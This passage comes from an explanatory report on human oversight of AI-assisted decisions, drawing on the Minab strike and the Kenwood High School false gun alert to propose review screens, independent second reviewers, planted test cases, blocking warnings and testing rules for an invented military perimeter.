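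The military had also not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence about a strike. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent case. A US official said the investigation was meant to replace that stage, but one of the sources said both could have gone ahead at once. The offices that normally examine such cases had also shrunk, and the Daily Beast reports staff cuts of up to 90% in Pentagon oversight offices.

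The Pentagon moved much faster after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Within a month, it had accepted responsibility and described what had happened. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for Minab, although Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Bloomberg reported in mid-October that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections of 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

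Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir nevertheless made dozens of changes after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg. The Maven software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

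These changes address the right problem, since software can find a mismatch between an old record and a recent image, and a person can check it. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. The 2019 note failed for the same reason that a flag can fail now: if an analyst removes a school from one list after seeing a flag, the old entry remains for the next person who compiles a list, unless somebody also corrects the source.

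Commanders reportedly had warnings before the strike and bypassed them, so more warnings may achieve little if a commander in a hurry can dismiss them just as easily. No public figures show how many wrong records the new version catches or how many false flags it raises. If, hypothetically, 1% of 13,000 targets had seriously wrong descriptions and the software flagged 90% of those, it would miss 13. Any real check will miss some errors, and staff who had wrongly expected Maven to catch stale data may rely on it more heavily now that they have better reason to trust the list.

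In November, former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Such a tool can pass every performance test even as people properly check a smaller share of its targets.

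### Kenwood High School, 2025

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, police came even though reviewers had correctly judged a gun alert to be false. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. Staff in a central safety office review each alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nothing further should happen. Principals and others also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

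At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, Omnilert sent an alert about Taki Allen, a student sitting outside the school. Two school safety officials and a police department representative reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17, the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. Because it was after hours, the officer called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on students who had been eating crisps.

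The error is usually described as the software mistaking a bag of Doritos for a gun, which may be slightly wrong. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* reports that Omnilert blamed unusual lighting, the bag's colours and how the student held it. The state's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not the bag. Allen told a local television station that he held the bag with "two hands and one finger out", which fits either explanation.

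The principal missed the cancellation, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report. The alert arrived as a text message with a link. The principal opened the video, paused it and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could lead a user to overlook the later text. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and learned of the cancellation only after police had searched the grounds.

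Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. Some of them could miss a cancellation. If each had a hypothetical 98% chance of noticing it, independently of the others, the chance that all 15 would notice is about 74%. In roughly one case in four, somebody would still believe the alert was live. This shows why the inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. The report also recommended that everyone use the same app and that training take place twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that principals had received the original training, because nobody produced attendance records.

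The principal also had no good reason to think this alert was probably real, because staff had received thousands since 2023 and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. Four students sued Omnilert, the county and the school board in November 2026. Their complaint alleges that the software reported 90% confidence, and that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it without spotting the mistake (Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026)). No court has tested these claims. If the 90% figure is right, the software's confidence score was a poor guide to how often such alerts turn out to be real threats.

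By the time police set out, the report had become "a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds like something a witness saw. An officer who knew that the only evidence was one software alert, and that reviewers had cancelled it, might have walked over without drawing a gun. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes the officers doubting the alert, so they did learn at some point that the report came from Omnilert, but by then they had already detained the student.

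Police and school officials could act on the alert without going through the office that had cancelled it. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, the students are asking the court to bar the county from using the software until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. The school system has retrained administrators and says it will adopt the inspector general's recommendations.

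### How the four failures differ

| Case | What the system showed | What people did | Which check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Correct height and speed, no verdict on identity | Misreported the data and fired | Nobody compared the spoken reports with the screen |
| Patriot, Tornado | A wrong label, "anti-radiation missile" | Accepted it and fired | The crew had a minute and no independent source |
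| Minab | A wrong label from an old record, and reportedly warnings about its age | Bypassed the warnings and approved the strike | Doubts did not have to be resolved before the strike |
| Kenwood | A false gun alert | Cancelled it, but police still responded | The cancellation did not stop the response |

In three of the four cases, someone had the right answer, or at least a justified doubt, before anyone acted. They were an officer on the Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft was commercial, the 2019 analyst in the Minab case, and the three reviewers at Kenwood. None of them controlled the next step. The analyst was furthest from it, separated by seven years and an unconnected database, but the officer had no more effect despite being in the same room as the captain.

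Lack of time explains less of these failures than the debate about fast targeting suggests. The Patriot crew had about a minute and the captain of the Vincennes less than four. At Kenwood, 11 minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's report, and the record on Minab had been wrong for about a decade. More time would probably have helped the two air-defence crews. In the other two cases, the correction already existed, and more time would have helped only if someone had used the time to look for it.

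Four well-known failures cannot show how often oversight fails, because successful reviews rarely make the news. Baltimore County's reviewers had handled thousands of alerts before October 2025, and nobody has published a comparable count of the targets that US analysts removed before strikes on Iran.

The cases show why a general instruction to trust the software less would be a poor remedy. It might have helped the Patriot crew by making them hesitate long enough for the label to change, but the captain of the Vincennes needed to trust the recorded altitude more and his crew's reports less. At Minab, more distrust of Maven's list would have helped only if it had led someone to look at the building again. At Kenwood, the reviewers had already rejected the alert.

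## Designing the operator's screen and review procedure

A reviewer can stop an error only if the error is detectable, the reviewer can recognise it, and the reviewer's objection has an effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out these conditions in *Keeping an Eye on AI* and warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. At Kenwood High School, the reviewers recognised the error and cancelled the alert, but this did not stop the police.

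Screen design and review rules can help with all three. Most experiments on them come from medicine, where researchers can compare each decision with a known diagnosis. These experiments are good evidence of how people respond to a machine's output, but weaker evidence of how much a given measure would help at a military base.

### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

Even experts often follow a wrong suggestion if they see it before making up their minds. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

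The screen can hide the machine's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgement, to prevent anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people judged three defendants from witness statements, and in the third case a supposed AI gave a verdict that contradicted the statements. Of those who judged this case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards.

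But most of the benefit disappeared once the first group saw the verdict too. When they had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% in the group that had seen the AI first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result.

Few people adopted the AI's wrong verdict. In the group that judged first, 32 of 74 people gave the right final answer and 10 sided with the AI, so the other 32 must have chosen the only other option, a "medium" probability of guilt. The AI had mostly made people unsure. Their uncertainty is useful if the procedure refers unsure answers to someone else, but not if it treats them as no objection.

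Other results are also mixed. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people chose substitutes for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. According to Agudo and colleagues, those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better and followed it less often. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three measures of this general kind, known as cognitive forcing, did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's evidence moved strongly towards the AI's answer, while those who worked with it from the start kept more independent judgement. That comparison involved only 11 doctors, and all three trainees were in the group that worked with the AI from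 the start.

Hiding the machine's verdict also has drawbacks. The forcing measures that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Hiding the verdict may also reduce accuracy when the machine is usually right. In a simulated drone-surveillance mission in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022), 41 people classified soldiers as friendly, neutral or enemy with software that was right about 92% of the time. They identified 89.1% of targets correctly when the software had preselected a label for them to confirm, and 84.3% when it offered no label.

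The best reason to record a judgement first is therefore to keep a record of any disagreement. If the software locks the entry, the reviewer can still change their mind, but the original disagreement remains on record. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party settle such disagreements.

The verdict must also stay hidden everywhere else on the screen. During a nationwide introduction of AI in breast screening, radiologists could already see the AI's prediction in the list of waiting cases, and some used it to decide which software to read each case in, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. On a perimeter operator's screen, a red border or a list sorted by intent score would reveal the verdict in the same way.

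### Evidence and its age

Once the verdict appears, the reviewer needs evidence to check it against. For a label, this may be a video clip and a map; for an intent score, it is the list of cues that raised the score, with the source of each. Cues from one source should share a line, so that the reviewer sees a watch-listed house, a phone at that house and a report about its resident as one fact instead of three. Added detail affected decisions in the Israeli experiment.

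The wording of an alert can also affect the operator's decision. In a web experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental-health crises. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports that a biased AI's recommendations led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the biased AI gave descriptive flags instead, participants kept their original, unbiased judgement. At the perimeter, a descriptive flag would be "left the road 400 metres back, carrying a long object", while a recommendation would be "send an armed patrol".

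The screen should also show the age of each piece of evidence, measured from the newest independent observation, such as a satellite image or a visit. The date of the last review is a poor guide, as the repeated reviews at Minab showed. As a hypothetical example, if 2% of buildings changed their use each year, about 13% of the entries would be wrong after seven years without a new observation, and about 18% after ten. The recommendation to show this date is based on failures like Minab, not on experiments.

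An operator with 20 seconds cannot examine ten sources, so the first view should probably show only the clip, the two or three cues that contributed most to the score, and the age of the oldest evidence.

### Uncertainty

Some systems withhold verdicts that are rated unreliable and leave the decision to a person. Designers often assume that people then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. The table covers the diagnoses that the AI mostly got wrong.

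| Clinicians' treatment decisions | No AI | AI's verdict shown | AI's verdict withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, withholding the AI's wrong verdicts eliminated almost all the additional needless treatment but none of the additional missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a withheld verdict to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had ticked a box to confirm that it didn't indicate a diagnosis either way. The test also favored the software, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong verdict, which no real system could do.

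Experience with such tools may reduce the errors caused by withholding verdicts. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had that experience and by 13 points among those who didn't. But Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

For a guard, the equivalent of a missed treatment is an intruder nobody stops. If the perimeter software cannot assess a track, it should therefore keep the track in the operator's list, mark it "not assessed", and require the operator to respond.

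When the software gives a score, an operator would learn more from "3 of the last 100 alerts like this were real" than from "90% hostile", because the first figure reflects how common real threats are at that base. The base can calculate that figure only if it records what each alert turned out to be. Reminding people that the software makes mistakes may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which participants classified fictitious tissue samples with a biased AI, and reports that warnings reduced how much they adopted its bias.

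A display of uncertainty can cause trouble. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) give the example of a light that is green when a score is above 50% and red when it is below, so it flickers when the score hovers around 50%. Requiring the score to move some distance past 50% before the light changes would prevent this. They also note that AI systems routinely lack any method for measuring their own uncertainty, in which case the number on the screen may mean very little.

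### Explanations

If the software explains its verdict, a reviewer may be able to spot bad reasoning, but explanations can also make people accept wrong advice more often. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch.

Designers can test an explanation by asking whether operators can check it faster than they could judge the scene themselves. If the screen shows "Hostile because of the long object in his right hand", with a box around the object, the operator can check the claim in a second or two. Checking "Hostile because his movements resemble those of earlier attackers" takes longer than watching the man and forming an opinion, so a busy operator will probably either accept it or ignore it. Explanations are therefore likely to help more with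 labels than with judgements of intent, which most need checking.

Another weakness is that most explanations support only one answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises even designs that show the explanation first and hold back the recommendation, because they still give no useful information about the alternatives. It proposes organising decision support around several hypotheses. For the walker at the perimeter, the screen might list "scout", "farmer" and "off-duty guard", with the evidence for and against each. The operator might then notice that a closed road explains the detour equally well under all three.

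A language model could write such a list, but it could also write a persuasive paragraph supporting a wrong verdict. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than the output deserves, though the review found no study that tested this directly. A safer format is a short list in which each item links to a clip or report, and the software leaves out any claim it cannot link.

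### A second reviewer

In the aircraft experiment described earlier, civilians followed wrong advice about 18% of the time. Suppose two reviewers at the perimeter each accept 18% of wrong alerts. If they decide independently, both accept

0.18 × 0.18 = 0.032, or about 3%

If the second reviewer always copies the first, both accept 18%, and the second review adds nothing. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time and decides independently otherwise, both accept 0.18 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18), or about 11%.

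Reviewers who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. Suppose one wrong alert in five is very convincing, and each reviewer accepts 82% of those but only 2% of the rest. Each reviewer then accepts 18% of all wrong alerts, and both accept about 13%, because they tend to accept the same convincing ones. The second reviewer therefore needs different evidence, such as another camera angle or a call to a patrol.

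The effect of a second reviewer also depends on what happens when the two disagree. The next table assumes that the reviewers decide independently and that each also misses 16% of real intruders, the miss rate in the luggage experiment when a tenth of the images contained a target.

| Rule (invented perimeter) | Wrong alerts that lead to action | Real intruders who lead to no action |
|---|---|---|
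| One reviewer decides | 18% | 16% |
| Both must agree to act | 3% | 29% |
| Either can order action | 33% | 3% |

It makes sense to require both reviewers to agree before anyone uses force, but to let either one send a patrol to look. A base that required agreement for both decisions would overlook nearly twice as many intruders.

In practice, second checks are rarely independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations that hospital staff carried out more than 90% of required double checks of medicines, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one,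 and adds that double-checking increases workload and diffuses responsibility.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had radiologists review mammograms that already carried the marks of a first reader, either a colleague or an AI. In 1,760 readings, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms and 20 of 52 misses, but also changed 68 correct readings to wrong ones. They accepted about half of the false alarms, although the radiologists who read first had wrongly flagged only about 15% of healthy breasts. Some of the difference must come from images that would mislead anyone, and some may come from seeing the marks. The study had no second readers who worked without the marks, so it can't separate the two.

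The odds that the second readers would overturn a wrong first reading were also about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. A reviewer may similarly check a target less carefully when it comes from a trusted analyst than when it comes straight from the software.

Another danger is social loafing, which Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) define in *Lean back or lean in?* as putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier research found social loafing when the partner performed well, but not when the partner was only moderately reliable. A very good first reviewer may therefore make the second one less careful.

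To be independent, the second reviewer should start from the raw evidence, commit to an answer before seeing anyone else's, and use at least one source the first reviewer did not. It also helps if the second reviewer does not report to the first, and if the base counts each reviewer's misses separately. If it counts only the pair's misses, each reviewer can assume the other will catch an error.

### Planted test cases

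Many airports insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the pictures of real bags, and many countries require them to. When a screener reports one of these images, the system immediately shows that it was a test. Airports use the results to find screeners who miss too many. Perimeter surveillance systems could similarly insert recorded or simulated intruders among the real alerts.

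In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that such tests also help people detect real targets. Student participants searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, cutting misses by about a quarter, with no significant change in false alarms. The planted targets probably helped by making targets seem more common, which drew people's eyes towards similar shapes.

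When the researchers planted only one kind of target, people became no better at finding the other kind. But people did improve at finding a kind that made up only a fifth of the planted targets. A base should therefore plant a variety of intruders, including a man crawling under a tarpaulin.

Becker and colleagues also list several remedies that did not solve the problem, including making people wait before they could answer and showing them in real time which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. So a minimum review time may not achieve much alone, since people can spend the extra seconds without searching any better.

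Planting ten clips a day at the perimeter would give about two planted clips for every real intruder, the same ratio as in the first of these experiments. This would raise the share of alerts that contain an intruder from 4.5% to about 13% and add half an hour of checking. It would also let the base estimate the operators' detection rate, which it cannot otherwise know because an intruder whom everyone overlooks leaves no record. If operators caught 240 of the 300 clips planted in a month, their true detection rate for such clips would probably be between about 75% and 84%.

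The base could also plant wrong outputs, such as a farmer labelled "hostile", to measure how often operators accept them. It could test for errors of omission by showing operators clips in which a man climbs the fence and the software raises no alert.

Planted cases have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the images planted in airport screening sometimes contain visible artefacts or show unrealistic scenarios, which could make them less effective. Screeners might learn to recognise planted images rather than weapons. At an armed site, the software must also remove a planted clip before anyone outside the control room can respond to it.

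### Limits on alerts

Hospitals show what happens when the number of alerts isn't limited. In one large US health system, staff treating inpatients received 53,106 pop-up warnings a month, according to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. Staff spent about 71 hours on them, or less than five seconds each. The paper also cites research in which staff ignored as many as 96% of alerts, and notes that the best number of alerts is unknown.

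The earlier queue formula suggests a limit of about ten alerts an hour for the perimeter, or fewer if alerts tend to come in clusters. At ten an hour, the operator finishes the average check about four and a half minutes after the alert sounds, just before a person 400 metres away would reach the fence. At 12 an hour, the operator finishes the average check too late.

A limit on alerts is useful only if the base decides what happens to alerts that exceed it. If the software hides them, the limit causes missed threats. The software could instead combine alerts about things that move together, so that a herd of goats counts as one alert, and send the rest to another operator. The base could also raise the alert threshold, but it should choose that setting in advance rather than leave it to a tired operator.

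Mobility Engineering Technology's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes a more ambitious approach, sponsored by the US Air Force, in which a program moves tasks between an analyst and the software according to the analyst's performance and physical signs of workload. Its designers tested the program's decision rules in computer simulations, not with real analysts. The program could also hand more decisions to the software when the analyst is least able to check them.

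### Warnings that block approval

In hospital software, a soft stop usually requires the user only to acknowledge a warning, while a hard stop blocks the user entirely or until they take a significant step, such as consulting an expert, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. By this definition, the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed at Minab worked as soft stops.

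Alerts that interrupt people change what they do. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that randomised trials support such alerts, and that none of the trials it reviewed had tested passive ones. But it also cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. A hard stop, which blocks an action until the user takes a further step, is much harder to ignore. When one hospital required doctors to telephone the laboratory before ordering a duplicate test, they telephoned for only 3% of the warnings, according to *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*.

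A duplicate blood test is seldom urgent, though, and hard stops can do harm when time matters. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes a near hard stop that caused clinically important treatment delays. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide can't wait for someone to answer the phone. Blocking warnings suit planned strikes on fixed targets, where a delay usually does less harm than a mistake.

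The work can be manageable if few targets need it. Suppose 5% of a list of 1,000 targets have evidence that is too old, and updating each one takes 20 minutes. Five people could update all 50 in under three and a half hours. If half the list triggered the warning, the same people would need more than 33 hours each, and commanders would soon ask for a way to bypass it.

If the commander who wants the strike can clear a block by typing a reason, the block is only a slower soft stop. It would be better to require new evidence to clear it, entered by someone who did not propose the target.

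The most important setting is what the software does when nobody responds. Rebensky and colleagues also tested a version in which the software confirmed its own labels and people could change them afterwards. Overall accuracy was 88.5%, almost the same as the 89.1% when people had to confirm each label, but people left more of the wrong labels uncorrected. Each mission had only two wrong labels, so this evidence is weak, but it supports a rule that the software should never treat a lack of response as approval.

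### A review procedure for the perimeter

The following procedure combines these measures for the invented base. It assumes one operator on duty, a second reviewer at another post, and a commander who alone can authorise force except in immediate self-defence.

1. The software groups tracks that move together and puts first the one that will reach the fence soonest. The operator sees the video, the map and the list of patrols, but no label or intent score. After ten alerts in an hour, further ones go to the second reviewer. *Basis:* experiments give mixed support for hiding the verdict. The order and the limit are reasoned proposals.

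2. Within a minute, the operator records what the object is, what it is doing, and whether to dismiss the alert, keep watching or send a patrol. The software locks this entry. *Basis:* experiments show that people judge more accurately before they see a wrong verdict than after it.

3. The screen then shows the machine's label, the cues behind its intent score, the source and age of each cue, and how often similar alerts were real. If the software has no score, the screen shows "not assessed". The operator can revise the first answer, and the software keeps both. *Basis:* an experiment supports descriptive wording. Showing the age of the evidence and the local frequency are reasoned proposals.

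4. If the operator's first or revised answer is to send a patrol, one goes to look, whatever the machine's score. If the operator is unsure, or wants to dismiss an alert that has a high intent score or none, the second reviewer receives the raw video and a view from another camera, without either answer. Either person can send the patrol. *Basis:* observations in hospitals support independent checks. The rule that either can act is a reasoned proposal based on the arithmetic above.

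5. If an approaching person comes within 100 metres of the fence before anyone has decided, the floodlights come on, a recorded warning plays, and a patrol goes to look. Running out of time never authorises force. *Basis:* a reasoned proposal, with limited support from the drone simulation.

6. Before authorising force, the commander sees the first judgements of both reviewers beside the machine's output. The system blocks approval until both reviewers have separately judged the person hostile and someone other than the commander has resolved every warning about old or missing evidence. If the reviewers disagree, the patrol keeps its distance and continues to watch. Guards under attack can still defend themselves under their rules of engagement. *Basis:* hard stops change behaviour in hospitals, but the studies described here did not test them for decisions about force.

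7. If a reviewer cancels an alert after a patrol has left, the cancellation goes directly to the patrol leader, who must acknowledge it. *Basis:* a reasoned proposal, prompted by Kenwood.

8. Each day the software plants ten clips for each reviewer and removes each clip as soon as the reviewer locks an answer, before a patrol can respond. *Basis:* laboratory experiments support planted cases, and airports already use them.

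A person walking towards the fence at 5 km/h from 400 metres away is 100 metres from it after 3 minutes and 36 seconds. The average wait on a normal day is 25 seconds, so the operator makes a first judgement within about 85 seconds of the alert. That leaves the second reviewer a little over two minutes, which is not long enough for a full check. If the reviewer has not finished by then, the patrol goes.

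The extra work is modest. With the intent filter from the earlier example, about 14 alerts a day would have high scores, and 3.8 of them would be real intruders. At the error rates used above, the operator would dismiss about nine of the 14, and the second reviewer would need roughly half an hour to check those nine. About once every two days, the second reviewer would catch an intruder whom the operator had dismissed, and would send one or two needless patrols a day. Those figures assume that the two reviewers make different mistakes. The base could test this by showing both the same planted clips and counting how often they miss the same one.

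## Oversight before and after an operation: testing, authority and law

By the time an alert reaches the operator and the review procedure for the perimeter begins, other people have set the alert threshold, tested the software and decided when guards may use force. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues that such earlier decisions matter most. He considers a person who can overrule the software at the last moment the least reliable safeguard in combat, where there is little time and mistakes are often irreversible.

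### The white van

Santoro gives the example of a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, with few other details. Soldiers or a drone then spot a white van, which may or may not carry explosives. An operator considers how it moves, when it appears and whether its behaviour fits local habits. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a person, developers can in principle put them into a model, and that otherwise the operator is relying on intuition distorted by stress and fatigue.

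Someone also has to weigh attacks on harmless vans against hostile vans that get through. Santoro thinks commanders should settle this in advance, because operators under pressure will not settle it consistently. A simple formula shows what they would have to decide. If *F* is the harm from acting against a harmless van and *M* is the harm from ignoring a hostile one, acting does less expected harm when

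probability that the van is hostile > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If commanders consider an attack on a harmless van nine times as bad as letting a hostile one pass, the probability that the van is hostile has to exceed 90% before they attack. A probability of about 5% is enough to send a patrol to look, if a wasted trip is a twentieth as bad as a missed attacker.

Suppose 200 white vans cross the district in a day and one is hostile. If an odd route is ten times as common among hostile vans as among harmless ones, seeing a van take it raises the probability that the van is hostile from 0.5% to about 5%, which justifies a patrol at most. To reach 90%, the cues together would have to be about 1,800 times as likely in a hostile van as in a harmless one.

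The opposing view is that only a person on the spot can judge context, because combat is too varied for any set of training data to cover. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model, a hurried person is unlikely to do better. But Santoro assumes that both have to answer at once. A person who does not understand a situation can hold fire, call a patrol or shout a warning, while a classifier with only two labels will still pick one. Developers can add "unknown" as a third label, but someone then has to find out more.

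The argument is more convincing when the operator has, in Santoro's words, "no more information than the system itself possesses", and so can add little except a second opinion on the same data. That is a reason to give the operator another source, such as a local adviser who knows why vans take that road, but not necessarily to remove the operator's veto.

Santoro would keep people in the field as monitors who watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, instead of second-guessing each decision. This is useful, but monitors lose concentration on long watches too, and gradual failures are hard to see. If a system's error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a statistical test would need roughly 800 decisions with known outcomes to have a good chance of detecting the change. A force that strikes hundreds of targets a day may not learn the outcomes for weeks.

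The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven make a more general case for control in advance in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that people can control a system without operating it at the critical moment if two conditions hold. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people responsible for it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for the results, so having someone press "approve" without understanding the system would not be enough.

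Human control before an operation can be enough only if the facts people relied on remain true or the system can detect that they have changed. If a targeting system cannot detect that a barracks has become a school, prior control is not enough, however carefully its designers set the threshold.

### Settling limits in advance

Whoever sets the threshold should answer for the results. At the perimeter, that would be the base commander, advised by a lawyer and by someone who knows how many alerts the reviewers can handle. A vendor's default setting of 0.70 doesn't show how many mistakes to expect, so the commander should see the choice in those terms, such as 100 false alerts a day and one intruder in 20 missed.

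The error rate accepted in decisions about force is also a legal matter. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that accepting the 10% error rate reported for Lavender broke the laws of war because it made strikes on impermissible targets virtually certain. The Israeli military disputes the reporting behind this argument. A measured error rate is not unlawful in itself, since every method of choosing targets produces some mistakes and the law does not punish all of them. But if commanders know that one name in ten is wrong, and longer checks would find many of the wrong ones, they can hardly claim to have done everything feasible.

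Limits on place, time and target type reduce the number of situations that planners have to foresee. The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked in Geneva on such limits for these weapons, which select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. Under the group's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025), states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can make by itself, and a system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.

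Some types of target stop being lawful faster than others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a soldier may be wounded or surrendering.

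Planners can turn the same reasoning into expiry dates for intelligence. If things change at a steady rate and the accepted share of outdated entries is small, then

maximum age ≈ accepted share of outdated entries / share that changes per unit of time

If 2% of buildings change their use each year and a commander accepts that 1% of entries may be outdated, each entry expires after six months. If soldiers use a bus for six hours on average, the same limit makes its entry expire in less than four minutes, so somebody would have to watch the bus until the strike. An expiry date, unlike the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike, should take the target off the list until someone observes it again.

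Someone also needs the authority to suspend the system and should know beforehand when to do so. At the perimeter, the operator on duty could switch off the intent scores if several cameras failed or if reviewers missed too many planted clips. The base would then return to detection alone, with more staff on watch. An air-defence crew needs a tested manual mode, because turning everything off would leave it unprotected. Everyone who gives orders has to know which mode is active. Reportedly, not everyone did before a Patriot battery shot down a US jet in 2003.

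### Testing people and software together

Testing the software and its operators separately can overestimate how well they will perform together. Suppose the perimeter detector catches 95% of staged intruders, and operators catch 93% of the intruders shown to them in a classroom test where half the clips contain one. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the base will catch 88% of intruders. But if operators missed 16% to 30% of intruders, as people did with rare targets in the luggage experiment, the detector and operators together would catch only 67% to 80%.

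A better test would measure the final decision. Operators would work a normal shift, with a realistic number of alerts, the usual interruptions and some wrong labels, while people posing as intruders approached the fence. Testers would count how many of them a patrol reached in time and how many harmless people the guards confronted. They could repeat the test with the intent scores turned off to see whether the scores helped.

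Such tests need more trials than people may expect. If guards stop all 59 staged intruders, testers can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that software misclassifies fewer than one friendly aircraft in a million, it would have to classify about three million friendly tracks without a mistake. Testers can get that many tracks only from simulations or recorded data, which may not contain the conditions that cause the next error.

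In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS called for testing with realistic simulations of use in operational environments. The July 2026 draft added variable environments, according to the ICRC. Neither description requires ordinary operators to take part, so an armed force could satisfy the wording by testing with well-rested engineers who know the software well.

Overnight retraining, such as Maven's in Ukraine, can correct some errors but introduce new ones. The December draft included legal reviews of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies or attacks targets. A full trial after every update would make overnight improvements impossible. A reasonable compromise would be to test each new version on a fixed set of recorded tracks before use, and repeat the trial with operators whenever the results change noticeably.

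### Logs, overrides and investigations

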